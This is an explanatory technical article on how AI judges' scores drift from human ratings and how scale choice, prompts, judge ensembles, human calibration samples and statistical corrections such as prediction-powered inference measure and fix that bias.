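Better vision should make judges less lenient about flaws they now miss, such as misspelt signs and misplaced shadows. There are signs of progress, since the newest of the nine judges that Khanbayov and Kurban tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was the best both at detecting false visual details and at changing its verdict when the image changed. But better vision wouldn't help a judge that already detects that the park's name isn't visible, or one that rates its own captions higher because of their wording. It also wouldn't remove scoring patterns learnt from human raters.

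Getting better at finding flaws would make a judge less reluctant to reject only to the extent that the reluctance comes from missed flaws. In the example with 30% bad outputs, the gap would fall from +0.20 to +0.08 if the judge learnt to catch half of the bad outputs it now passes. A judge that began to find flaws the human panel misses could end up scoring lower than the panel.

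## How the scale, the prompt and the choice of judge change the gap

Part of the gap between a judge and a human panel depends on decisions researchers make when they set up the judge, such as which rating scale it uses and how detailed its instructions are. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested several of these decisions together in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (October 2026). They combined ten reasoning models with four scales and three levels of prompt detail, which gave 120 versions of the judge. Each version rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity.

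The AI judges scored on scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. The shortest prompt gave only the task and the scale, while the longest described every score and included worked examples. Ten people rated each sentence for sentiment and 15 people rated each for toxicity, always from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted the AI judges' scores to that scale.

The judges' average scores were close to people's. The absolute gap averaged 0.11 points, or 0.07 on a 1-to-5 scale, and only 7% of the versions were off by more than 0.3. Individual scores were less accurate, with a mean absolute error of 0.49. The table shows how much the gap changed when the researchers changed one decision and kept the others fixed.

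| Decision changed | Sentiment: average (largest) shift | Toxicity: average (largest) shift | Toxicity without the −3-to-3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 (0.24) | 0.19 (0.93) | 0.07 (0.29) |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 (0.26) | 0.15 (0.71) | 0.13 (0.44) |
| Model | 0.08 (0.39) | 0.15 (0.53) | 0.15 (0.53) |

Changing the scale alone could thus move the average by 0.93 points, but only because of the −3-to-3 scale. On that scale, a harmless sentence should get a −3 for toxicity. But 0 looks like the natural score for a neutral sentence, and a 0 converts to a 4 on the 1-to-7 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is probably why judges using the −3-to-3 scale overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points. Longer prompts reduced the problem.

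They call the model the main source of variation, although the scale had a slightly larger average effect over both tasks (0.13 points, compared with 0.11). Excluding the −3-to-3 scale, the model had the largest effect. Each model tended to err in the same direction on both tasks, scoring either too high or too low, but its rank among the ten models was much less stable. For toxicity, GLM-5.3 agreed best with people under four of the 12 combinations of scale and prompt, but came ninth under two others.

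The same models, given the correct answers, also marked responses to 600 difficult exam questions as right or wrong. Wrong responses marked right made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Combined with the number of errors, these figures imply that the share of responses they marked right was 2.1 percentage points too high with the shortest prompt and 0.2 points too high with the longest.

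However, the longest prompt didn't make the judges more accurate. Total errors rose from 406 to 475 in 12,000 verdicts because the judges rejected about three times as many correct answers. The longest prompt also told them to fail any answer with a critical error, even if its conclusion looked plausible, and this harsher rule may have made them stricter, rather than the added detail. The researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge versions agreed on it, so they could not have detected leniency that nearly all the judges shared.

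These results are all for text. A scale centred on zero could easily confuse an image judge too, since 0 looks like the score for an average picture. The gaps are less likely to stay this small for images, because a judge can read every word of a short sentence but may miss a visual flaw such as a sixth finger. Several of the gaps for images and video in earlier studies were at least three times as large as 0.07. Image judges can also differ from each other by more than these ten models did, as GPT-5 and Gemini did on scene coherence in *VIF-Bench*. The design decisions mattered more for toxicity, on which people agreed less, so they may also matter more for visual quality than for spelling.

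### From 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100

People also use scales differently, so changing the scale can change both the human and the model scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (January 2026) had 12 graduate students and six models rate the same 150 texts on three scales. Raters could use fractions on all three, so they could express the same opinion on any of them. The researchers then compared the students' average for each text with the models' average, using the absolute-agreement intraclass correlation (ICC), which counts a difference in level as disagreement.

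| Scale | ICC, people and models | Mean absolute error, share of range | ICC among people | ICC among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

The 0-to-5 scale did best and the 0-to-10 scale worst. The differences are small for a sample of 150, where each ICC between people and models has a margin of roughly 0.05 either way. (Using the same texts on every scale makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that.)

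Some of the drop on the 0-to-10 scale seems to come from the human raters. The models agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the others, while the students agreed slightly less. Among the six men, the ICC fell from 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale to 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale, but among the six women it hardly changed.

The best scale also varied with the material. Agreement was highest on a 0-to-10 scale for open-ended chatbot answers and on a 0-to-100 scale for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, although each result is based on only 25 texts. The choice of model mattered more than the scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, the ICC with human raters ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

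By contrast, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that finer scales did slightly better. Rounding may explain part of the difference. Their judges gave whole numbers on the 1-to-7 scale, so even a perfect judge could miss the panel mean by up to half a point. A judge scoring from 0 to 100 hardly has this problem, and neither did the judges that could use fractions. Neither study tested a 1-to-5 scale or images, so they give little reason to abandon a 1-to-5 scale that already works.

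### Averaging the judge's probabilities

A judge that writes "4" may have come close to writing "3". A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or number before it writes one, and a program can use the probabilities of the five scores to calculate a weighted average:

weighted score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5).

Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to a slide:

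| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Score × probability | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 3.60 |

The most probable score is 4, but the weighted score is 3.6. For a better slide, the probabilities might be 0, 0.05, 0.15, 0.50 and 0.30, which give a weighted score of 4.05. A judge that always writes its most probable score would give both slides a 4.

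Weighting also changes the signed gap. If a judge assigns a 70% probability to a 5 and 30% to a 4, its weighted score is 4.7 rather than 5. Weighting can only lower a 5 and only raise a 1, so it tends to reduce leniency on a set of good images, but it also makes scores at the very ends of the scale rarer. A team that already averages many randomly sampled ratings from the same prompt would see little change, since that average approaches the weighted score.

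*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, March 2025) tested the method on pairs of text responses with a known preference. The weighted average identified the preferred response better than the judge's most probable answer did in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored one response at a time from 1 to 9, without explaining their scores, using the weighted average raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

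Nearly all of that gain came from breaking ties, not from correcting pairs that the judge had put in the wrong order. Llama's most probable scores were tied in 35% of the pairs, and in those pairs the right answer had the higher weighted score 69% of the time. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so breaking ties added 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 7.1.

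Asking for an explanation before the score often made the results worse. Among the judges that gave weighted scores, the version without an explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Explanations reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from the equivalent of 0.41 points on a 1-to-5 scale to 0.16. Once a model has generated an explanation that supports a 4, it puts most of its probability on 4, so weighting changes the score little. Reasoning models, which generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, may therefore gain less from weighting.

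Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version that lowers each score according to how much of the judge's uncertainty lies below the average. It would give the first slide about 2.8 instead of 3.6. It slightly improved GPT-4o's accuracy in choosing between two answers, from 88.0% to 88.4%. But it lowers every uncertain score, so a team that reports averages could end up with scores that are too low instead of too high.

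The September 2025 paper by Girrbach and colleagues also compares judges' scores with ratings of single texts, given by people or by GPT-4. Weighting made almost no difference to this agreement. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average correlation was 0.60 with weighted scores and 0.61 with written scores from 1 to 10. Weighting did raise the model's accuracy in choosing between two answers, from 76% to 80%. Both results are what one would expect if weighting mainly breaks ties. Weighted scores also stay the same from run to run, whereas with ordinary sampling even the most stable judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time.

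Weighting failed for some judges. The correlation for Qwen3 14B fell from 0.53 with its written scores to 0.29, and Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, didn't follow the prompt. The researchers then trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal activations, which raised the correlation to 0.48, still below 0.53. Weighted scores can also stay bunched in a narrow range. Girrbach and colleagues point out that one can stretch and shift them freely, but needs human ratings to decide how far to shift them.

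### Yes-or-no checks

A checklist replaces the scale with yes-or-no questions. For the slide about diabetes symptoms, the questions might include "Is the title spelled correctly?" and "Does the slide mention thirst?" In *MDMR-Bench*, which tests images made from several reference pictures, Gemini-3-Pro writes such questions for each task. Some concern the whole image and others a single detail, and an image's score depends on how many answers are yes. Five auditors examined 2,962 of the questions and found 37 that were wrong, ambiguous or unanswerable.

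To test the judges, five people answered the questions about 800 images without knowing which generator had made them, which produced 5,924 majority decisions. Gemini-3-Pro, this time as the judge, matched 85.3% of these decisions, with a kappa of 0.64. Kappa was 0.62 for GPT-5.4 and 0.47 for the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B. Krippendorff's alpha among the people was 0.88, so the judges still had room to improve.

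The benchmark doesn't report how far Gemini's judgments ran above or below people's, but its figures allow a rough estimate. For yes-or-no answers, Pearson's correlation equals kappa only if the judge and the human raters say yes equally often. Gemini's correlation was 0.643 and its kappa was 0.642. If both were calculated from individual decisions, Gemini's share of yes answers was within about three percentage points of people's, so it was neither very lenient nor very severe overall. It could still have been lenient on one kind of question and severe on another.

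It is less clear that checklists agree with people better than scores do. Four judges agreed with each other more on the checklists than on scores, but judges that share the same errors can also agree. When Gemini scored images in the ordinary way, its alpha with human scores was 0.59, which isn't directly comparable with a kappa of 0.64. The human raters also answered questions that Gemini had written. If no question mentioned a flaw, neither the judge nor the raters could mark it down, and it wouldn't count as a disagreement.

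A checklist score also means something different from a score on a 1-to-5 scale. An image can pass nine checks out of ten and still be unusable because it fails the tenth. *VIEScore* addressed this problem by letting the lowest sub-score dominate the overall score.

### Asking the judge to be harsh

The easiest remedy for leniency is to ask the judge for stricter scores. In September 2026, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues tried this in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, using GPT-5.4 to judge screenshots of websites. An AI agent had used each site and suggested improvements, such as showing numeric clothing sizes beside the letter sizes. GPT-5.4 decided whether each suggestion would make a real difference to the user.

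The judge was too generous compared with the majority vote of three experts on 43 suggestions. Its false positive rate was 0.43. The researchers then told it to be "VERY HARSH" and to answer no unless it thought three human annotators would all agree, and kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

That improvement probably amounts to about two verdicts out of 43. The experts' labels were also uncertain, since their kappa was only 0.38 before they discussed their disagreements. The instruction requires a unanimous yes, while the experts' label required only two votes out of three, so a judge that followed the instruction perfectly would be stricter than the panel.

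An instruction to be harsh can also lower the scores of good items. The judge's pass rate falls whether it rejects more bad items or more good ones, but its verdicts improve only if it rejects more bad ones. In the clock-drawing study, a reworded prompt made GPT-5 harsher mainly on good drawings, while giving it scored examples reduced its errors. A team that adds such an instruction should therefore check the items that people passed separately from those they failed.

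Replacing GPT-5.4 with the newer GPT-5.5 raised kappa to 0.59, a bigger improvement than the extra sentence had made. GPT-5.5 also judged 64% of the main system's suggestions useful, compared with 45% for GPT-5.4.

### Changing the judge

In *MDMR-Bench*, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.4 scored the same images from ten generators, using the same questions. All ten generators scored lower under GPT-5.4, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about 0.1 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

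The difference on one criterion is larger than the overall figure. GPT-5.4's scores were on average 5.9 points lower for consistency with the reference pictures but 1.5 points higher for image quality, so it was not stricter on every criterion. The top three generators stayed in the same order, but the next three, which were within about a point of each other, changed places.

A difference between judges matters most when a study uses one judge for some systems and another for the rest. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (Venugopalan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models that write spoken descriptions of videos for blind viewers. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged most of the models and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged the others on two measures: the share of descriptions that deal with important things in the video, and how close each description comes to the event it describes. The chart marks which models had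 the newer judge, but if one judge is more lenient, the models it scored will still appear to write better descriptions. Having both judges score some of the same descriptions would show how large the effect is.

### Combining judges

Averaging the scores of several judges helps when some are lenient and others severe. If the judges score the same images, the gap of their average score is the average of their individual gaps. Judges with gaps of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 points therefore have a combined gap of +0.07, while judges with gaps of +0.3, +0.3 and +0.4 have a combined gap of +0.33.

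The models tested by Vaugrante and Hagendorff did differ in this way. Combining three of them, with any mix of scales and prompts, reduced the average size of the gap by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When the three judges shared the same scale and prompt, the reductions were 28% and 19%. Three judges whose gaps were independent and centred on zero would reduce it by about 42%. Adding a fourth or fifth judge reduced the gap only slightly more.

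Asking one judge several times is much less useful, because its votes tend to be wrong about the same items. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) measured this tendency in repeated votes on pairs of texts. The correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models on one benchmark, and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

If k judges make errors of the same typical size and any two of them have an error correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average, relative to that of one judge, is

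√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

| Error correlation | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The study measured right-or-wrong votes, so for scores these correlations are only illustrative. At a correlation of 0.95, five ratings cost five times as much as one and remove about 2% of the error. Yang and colleagues found that predictions of a jury's accuracy on that benchmark were typically off by 7.8 percentage points when errors were treated as independent, and by 0.8 when the measured correlation was used.

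Juries made up of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. One reason may be that all the judges received the same prompt. Another may be that a question that misleads one model is also hard for the others. For images, three judges from three companies could all overlook the same warped edge. Their close agreement would then make the score look more reliable, even though it would be just as lenient.

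## Checking a judge against a human sample and correcting its scores

Comparing AI judges with each other won't reveal a flaw that they all miss. To measure how far its judge departs from human raters, a team has to ask people to rate some of the same images. These images form a calibration set, which the team can use to find the judge's errors and help correct its scores.

### Drawing and rating the sample

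Suppose a team has 5,000 images from eight generators and a judge's scores for all of them. A check could go like this:

1. Fix the judge's version, prompt, rubric and settings.
2. Draw images at random from those the judge has scored, with a set number from each generator.
3. Have at least three people rate each image with the same rubric and material as the judge, without knowing the judge's score or which generator made the image.
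4. Calculate the signed gap, slope, mean absolute error and correlation for each criterion and each generator, with a 95% interval for each figure.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at its disagreements with human raters in the calibration set. Doing so fits the judge to those images, so its errors on the rest look smaller than they are. A team that wants to improve its prompt should use separate images for that.

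A random sample may contain few bad images, which makes the slope hard to estimate. The team can oversample images that the judge scored low, as long as it weights each group by its share of all the images. Suppose the judge gave 4,000 images a 4 or a 5 and the other 1,000 a lower score, and people rate 50 from each group. If the judge is 0.2 points too high on the first group and 0.8 too high on the second, the plain average of the two gaps is 0.5. The first group makes up 80% of the images and the second 20%, so the weighted average is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32.

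How many images people need to rate depends on the precision the team wants. These figures assume that the differences between judge and panel have a standard deviation of 0.7 and that the correlation is 0.7:

| Images rated | Margin of error for the gap | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.25 | 0.45 to 0.85 |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| 400 | ±0.07 | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human-rated items for each system and measure, and the paper's accompanying software, evalstats, gives no corrected results for fewer than 15. A sample of 30 is enough to detect a large gap between the judge and human raters, but it could easily miss a judge that scores images 0.2 points too high. If three raters each score 30 images from each of eight generators, they produce 720 ratings. Raters in *ImagenWorld* took 30 to 90 seconds per image, so this would take 6 to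 18 hours of work in total.

Separate figures for each generator are worth the extra effort. Shih and colleagues suggest that small corrections may be needed before anyone reads their judge's scores in isolation. But the judge's overall gap from the human scores was only −0.01, so correcting for that would leave its scores about 0.3 points too high for Gemini 2.5 and 0.2 points too low for Qwen 2.5. *GenExam* (2025), which tests image generators on exam-style tasks from several subjects, first had five experts score 250 images from GPT-Image-1, then extended the check to five other generators.

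A judge's scores can correlate with human ratings and still run high, so checking the correlation alone is not enough. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), people and three AI judges rated how similar pairs of images were. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.56 with people, compared with 0.48 between people. All three judges were nevertheless more tolerant than the human raters, and the paper concludes that their scores need recalibration before anyone uses them to set a quality threshold.

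Comparing systems on raw scores can mislead even when a judge agrees closely with human raters. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems, using biased judges and ordinary significance tests. A sound test finds a false difference in 5% of such cases. On rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on measures such as quadratic weighted kappa. A precise judge repeats a small bias consistently, and a significance test can't distinguish that bias from a real difference. For example, if a judge scores 500 images from each of two equally good generators, with a standard deviation of 1 for each set of scores, and favours one generator by 0.2 points, the false difference is more than three standard errors from zero.

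### Correcting single scores

A score map turns the judge's score for an image into an estimate of what people would give it. Three kinds are common:

| Map | What it does | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Subtracts the signed gap from every score | Compression, curved errors, wrong order |
| Linear map | Multiplies every score by one number and adds another | Curved errors, wrong order |
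| Monotone map | Gives each score its own replacement, without reversing any two | Wrong order, ties |

The invented judge always scores 1.5 + 0.5 × P, where P is the panel's score, so a linear map that doubles its score and subtracts 3 recovers P exactly. Doubling also doubles any random error, so the correction helps less when a real judge's scores are both noisy and squeezed into a narrower range.

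There are two reasonable ways to choose the line. One minimises squared error and is better for estimating a single image's score. Its slope is r × σP/σJ, where r is the correlation and σP and σJ are the panel's and the judge's standard deviations. If r is 0.7 and the spreads are equal, this line moves every score 30% of the way toward the average. That makes high scores too rare, so the other line is often better for estimating how many images would earn a 4 or more. Its slope is σP/σJ, which gives the corrected scores the same spread as the panel's.

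The usual monotone map matches percentiles, so a judge's score at the 80th percentile becomes the human score at the 80th percentile. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a map like this to predict how satisfied a particular user is with a chatbot's replies on a 1-to-5 scale. It ranks the judge's scores and replaces each with the score of the same rank from the user's ratings in other settings. Matching percentiles doesn't require items scored by both the judge and humans, but without such items it can't show whether the judge gave high scores to the right replies. Judge C in the ten-image example already uses each score as often as the panel does, so matching percentiles would leave its scores and errors unchanged.

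Sunkavalli tested all three maps on the Brazilian practice essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fitted each map on a random set of essays and tested it on 400 others, then averaged the results over 200 repetitions and 12 judges.

| Map | Essays used to fit it | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Constant shift | 10 | 167 |
| Constant shift | 30 | 162 |
| Constant shift | 100 | 160 |
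| Linear | 100 | 154 |
| Percentile | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the benefit of the constant shift. The linear map did best, but its lead was too small to be reliable, and the percentile map did worse because it fit chance patterns in the 100 essays. Every map left much of the error in place, though part of the remaining error was noise in the human scores.

The remaining error matters when scores are used to pass or fail essays. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays were passed by people but failed by Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges. Shifting its scores by a constant fitted on 100 essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then passed another 16% that people had failed, so about one decision in four was still wrong.

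With many more labels, a more flexible map may pay off. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a Bayesian linear map with a neural one in May 2026. The Bayesian method starts from the assumption that the judge is roughly right, with a slope near 1, and revises this as labels come in. The neural method trains a small network that can bend the map into any smooth shape. Both were tested on 200 chatbot answers:

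| Map | Labels | Error in the average | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Mismatch in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.896 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.896 | 0.031 |
| Neural | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.917 | 0.058 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.896 | 0.037 |
| Neural | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.922 | 0.026 |

With 100 labels, both the linear and neural maps nearly eliminated the error in the average score. Morandi recommends the linear map at that size, mainly because it matched the shape of the score distribution better, but the evidence for this recommendation is thin. The neural map already had lower mean absolute error and higher correlation. When Morandi repeated the linear fit with 50 random splits, its mismatch with the distribution's shape averaged 0.060, about the same as the neural map's result from a single fit.

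The set-up also favoured the neural map when labels were plentiful. GPT-4's scores stood in for human ratings, and the judge was a formula that included a curve no straight line can fit. The experiment shows that a linear map stops improving after about 100 labels if the judge's errors are nonlinear, but it doesn't show how nonlinear real judges' errors are.

All of these maps treat two images with the same judge score alike. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) add features such as the length of an answer. They assume that the judge responds to the same underlying quality as people, plus an extra amount for each feature. If the judge rewards length more than people do, the correction lowers its scores for long answers, which can change the ranking of answers as well as the overall level of the scores. Across six judges and two text benchmarks, this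 brought the judges' scores closer to human ratings.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) makes a similar argument about groups. A judge that scores long answers 0.3 points too high and equally many short ones 0.3 points too low has no average gap to correct. The paper's method corrects a judge's confidence within many groups at once. On pairs of text answers, it reduced the errors within groups and improved the judge's predictions of human choices.

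### Correcting an average

A team that only needs a generator's average score doesn't have to correct each image. It can use prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

corrected average = judge's average over all images + average of (P − J) over the labelled images,

where J is the judge's score. If the judge averages 3.90 over 5,000 images, and people score 100 randomly chosen ones 0.35 points lower than the judge does, the corrected average is 3.55. The judge can be biased in any way, because the second term measures the bias directly. The labelled images do have to be a random sample of the whole set.

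The uncertainty comes from both terms. With N images in all, n of them labelled, and σD for the standard deviation of the differences P − J,

standard error ≈ √(σJ²/N + σD²/n).

If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the differences have one of 0.7, the standard error is √(1/5,000 + 0.49/100), or 0.071. The 100 human scores alone, if they also have a standard deviation of 1, would give a standard error of 1/√100, or 0.10. Adding the judge's scores makes the estimate about as precise as one from 196 human scores alone. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 images scored by humans, so having the judge score 50,000 images instead of 5,000 would lower the standard error only to 0.070.

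A poor judge makes the estimate worse. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error would be 0.12, and the team would do better to ignore the judge. A tuned version of the method, known as PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

corrected average = people's average on the labelled images + λ × (judge's average over all images − judge's average on the labelled images).

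With a weight of 0, the judge's scores have no effect, and a weight of 1 gives the simple version. The best weight is close to the slope of the line that predicts human scores from the judge's. In the example, the best weight is about 0.75, which lowers the standard error from 0.071 to 0.066.

With the best weight, the benefit depends on the correlation between judge and people. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of human labels that would be equally precise without a judge:

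effective labels = n / (1 − r² × (1 − n/N)).

For 100 labels and 5,000 images, it gives these results:

| Correlation with people | Effective labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 132 |
| 0.7 | 192 |
| 0.9 | 485 |

Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests using a judge only if r² is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and dropping it if r² is below 0.2. GPT-5's scores for following visual instructions in *VIF-Bench* have a correlation of 0.76, so they would be well worth using. Its scores for scene coherence, at 0.53, fall between the two thresholds and would save few human labels.

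To compare two generators, a team needs human ratings for both, because the judge may favour one of them. If both were given the same prompts, people should rate both images for each prompt in the sample, so that differences in prompt difficulty cancel out.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested several corrections on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other chatbots. They used two GPT models as judges and a random tenth of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of chatbots, as the labelled set. Intervals based on the raw judgments were unreliable, and for some pairs they never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's 90% intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the simple version.

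However, by the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval of only 23 to 26 points. The judges were too inaccurate to help. One, for example, agreed with people on 64% of the votes for Claude and 50% of the votes against it. Correction removed the bias in the judges' scores, but using only the human votes would have avoided that bias too.

### Correcting a pass rate

For pass-or-fail verdicts, a team can also turn the pass-rate formula around. If the judge passes a share F of bad outputs and fails a share M of good ones, and its overall pass rate is p, then

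true pass rate = (p − F) / (1 − M − F).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The earlier judge passes 75% of bad outputs and fails 4% of good ones, so when 70% of the outputs are good, it passes 89.7%. The correction gives (0.897 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.04 − 0.75) = 0.147/0.21 = 0.70, the true share of good outputs.

Dividing by 0.21 multiplies any error in the numerator by nearly five, so if the judge's pass rate is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate is off by almost five. F and M are also uncertain because the team estimates them from its labelled outputs. The next table gives approximate standard errors, in percentage points, for 5,000 outputs, of which 70% are good and 100 are labelled. It compares this judge with one that misjudges 10% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones.

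| Method | Judge that passes 75% of bad outputs | Judge that is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Inverted pass-rate formula | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Tuned version | 4.4 | 2.9 |

Inverting the formula for the judge that rarely rejects anything gives a margin of error of about ±27 percentage points, three times the margin from the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the inverted formula is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. In their test on chatbot votes, the inverted formula's intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, so they excluded almost no possible values.

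Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, still recommend the inverted formula because it can work when new data differ from the labelled set. Suppose a team deliberately labels a set in which half the outputs are bad, then uses the reluctant judge on a new set in which only 10% are bad. The judge passes 85.5% of the labelled set, which is 35.5 points too many, and 93.9% of the new one. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 35.5 points and gets 58.4%, far below the true 90%. The inverted formula gives (0.939 − 0.75)/0.21, which is exactly 90%.

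The formula can correct for a change in the share of bad outputs only if F and M stay the same, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that this assumption is reasonable because the judge and prompt don't change. But a better generator may make subtler mistakes, which are easier to miss. If the judge passed 85% of the new set's bad outputs instead of 75%, its pass rate would rise by only one point, to 94.9%, but the corrected rate would be 94.8% instead of 90%.

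Lee and colleagues also ask when their correction beats using human labels alone. If half the outputs are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The same idea extends to a 1-to-5 scale. Instead of two error rates, the team estimates how often the judge gives each score to images that people scored 1, 2 and so on, which makes 20 rates. In a simulation with 1,000 papers, six possible scores and a judge that avoided extremes, the raw scores rated 312 papers "weak accept" instead of the true 250. The correction, using 200 labels, reduced this to about 265. With fewer labels, the team would have too few examples of some scores to estimate their rates and would have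 to merge those scores.

### Separating strict judges from bad images

Sometimes different judges score the work of different systems, as in *Mind The Gap*, the comparison of video descriptions. A low average can then result from weak output or a strict judge. The many-facet Rasch model, which testing researchers have long used for human examiners, estimates output quality and judge strictness separately.

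Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, give a version for 1-to-5 ratings:

log(probability of score c + 1 / probability of score c) = quality − severity − difficulty of the criterion − threshold c.

Each item has a single quality value, each judge has a single severity value, and the threshold measures how hard it is to get from one score to the next. Suppose an image has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.2. For a judge with a severity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.3, so a 4 is e^0.3, or 1.35, times as likely as a 3. For a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5, a 4 is 3.67 times as likely as a 3.

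The model can separate image quality from judge severity only if the judges score some of the same images. The difference between their scores on those images shows which judge is stricter, and the model uses it to adjust the other scores. Without human ratings, the model shows only how strict the judges are compared with each other. Sunkavalli included the human score as another rater and set its severity to zero, so that each judge's severity was relative to people. Every judge in that study scored every essay, so plain averages put the judges in the same order, and the model was convenient but not necessary.

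Giving each judge a single severity works much like shifting its scores by a constant, so it can't describe a judge that is lenient on bad images and harsh on good ones, or one that favors certain styles. Cong and colleagues looked at what a single severity leaves unexplained, using 17 small open models and eight people who rated 1,600 news summaries. On consistency with the source article, the AI judges had larger leftover errors than is typical on 75% of the summaries, compared with 51% for people. On coherence, the figures were 35% for the judges and 57% for people. People may therefore be most useful for checking consistency, where they were less erratic than the judges.

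### Why corrections expire

Sunkavalli collected over 100,000 scoring events for the August 2026 audit, at a cost of about $460. The audit covers only essays, but its lesson about new model versions probably applies to images too, since the same companies update their multimodal judges in the same way.

The 12 judges differed enormously in severity. On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a range of 219 points out of 1,000. Their correlations with people all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team choosing by correlation would hardly have noticed. Severity also changed when a newer version of a model scored the same essays:

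| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied even within one model family. The largest equals about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale. A correction fitted to Sonnet 4.5 would have added 56 points to each score. Using it on Sonnet 4.6 would have left scores 133 points too low, so pupils at a school that switched models mid-year would have appeared to get worse. Fitting a new correction on 100 essays removed this false decline on average, though any one attempt was typically off by 7 points.

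The team can check for such a change without new human ratings by keeping a fixed set of items, having the new version score them, and comparing the results with the old version's. In the audit, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point change needed about 100. The team should also save the old scores, because the old version may become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did for Sunkavalli during the study.

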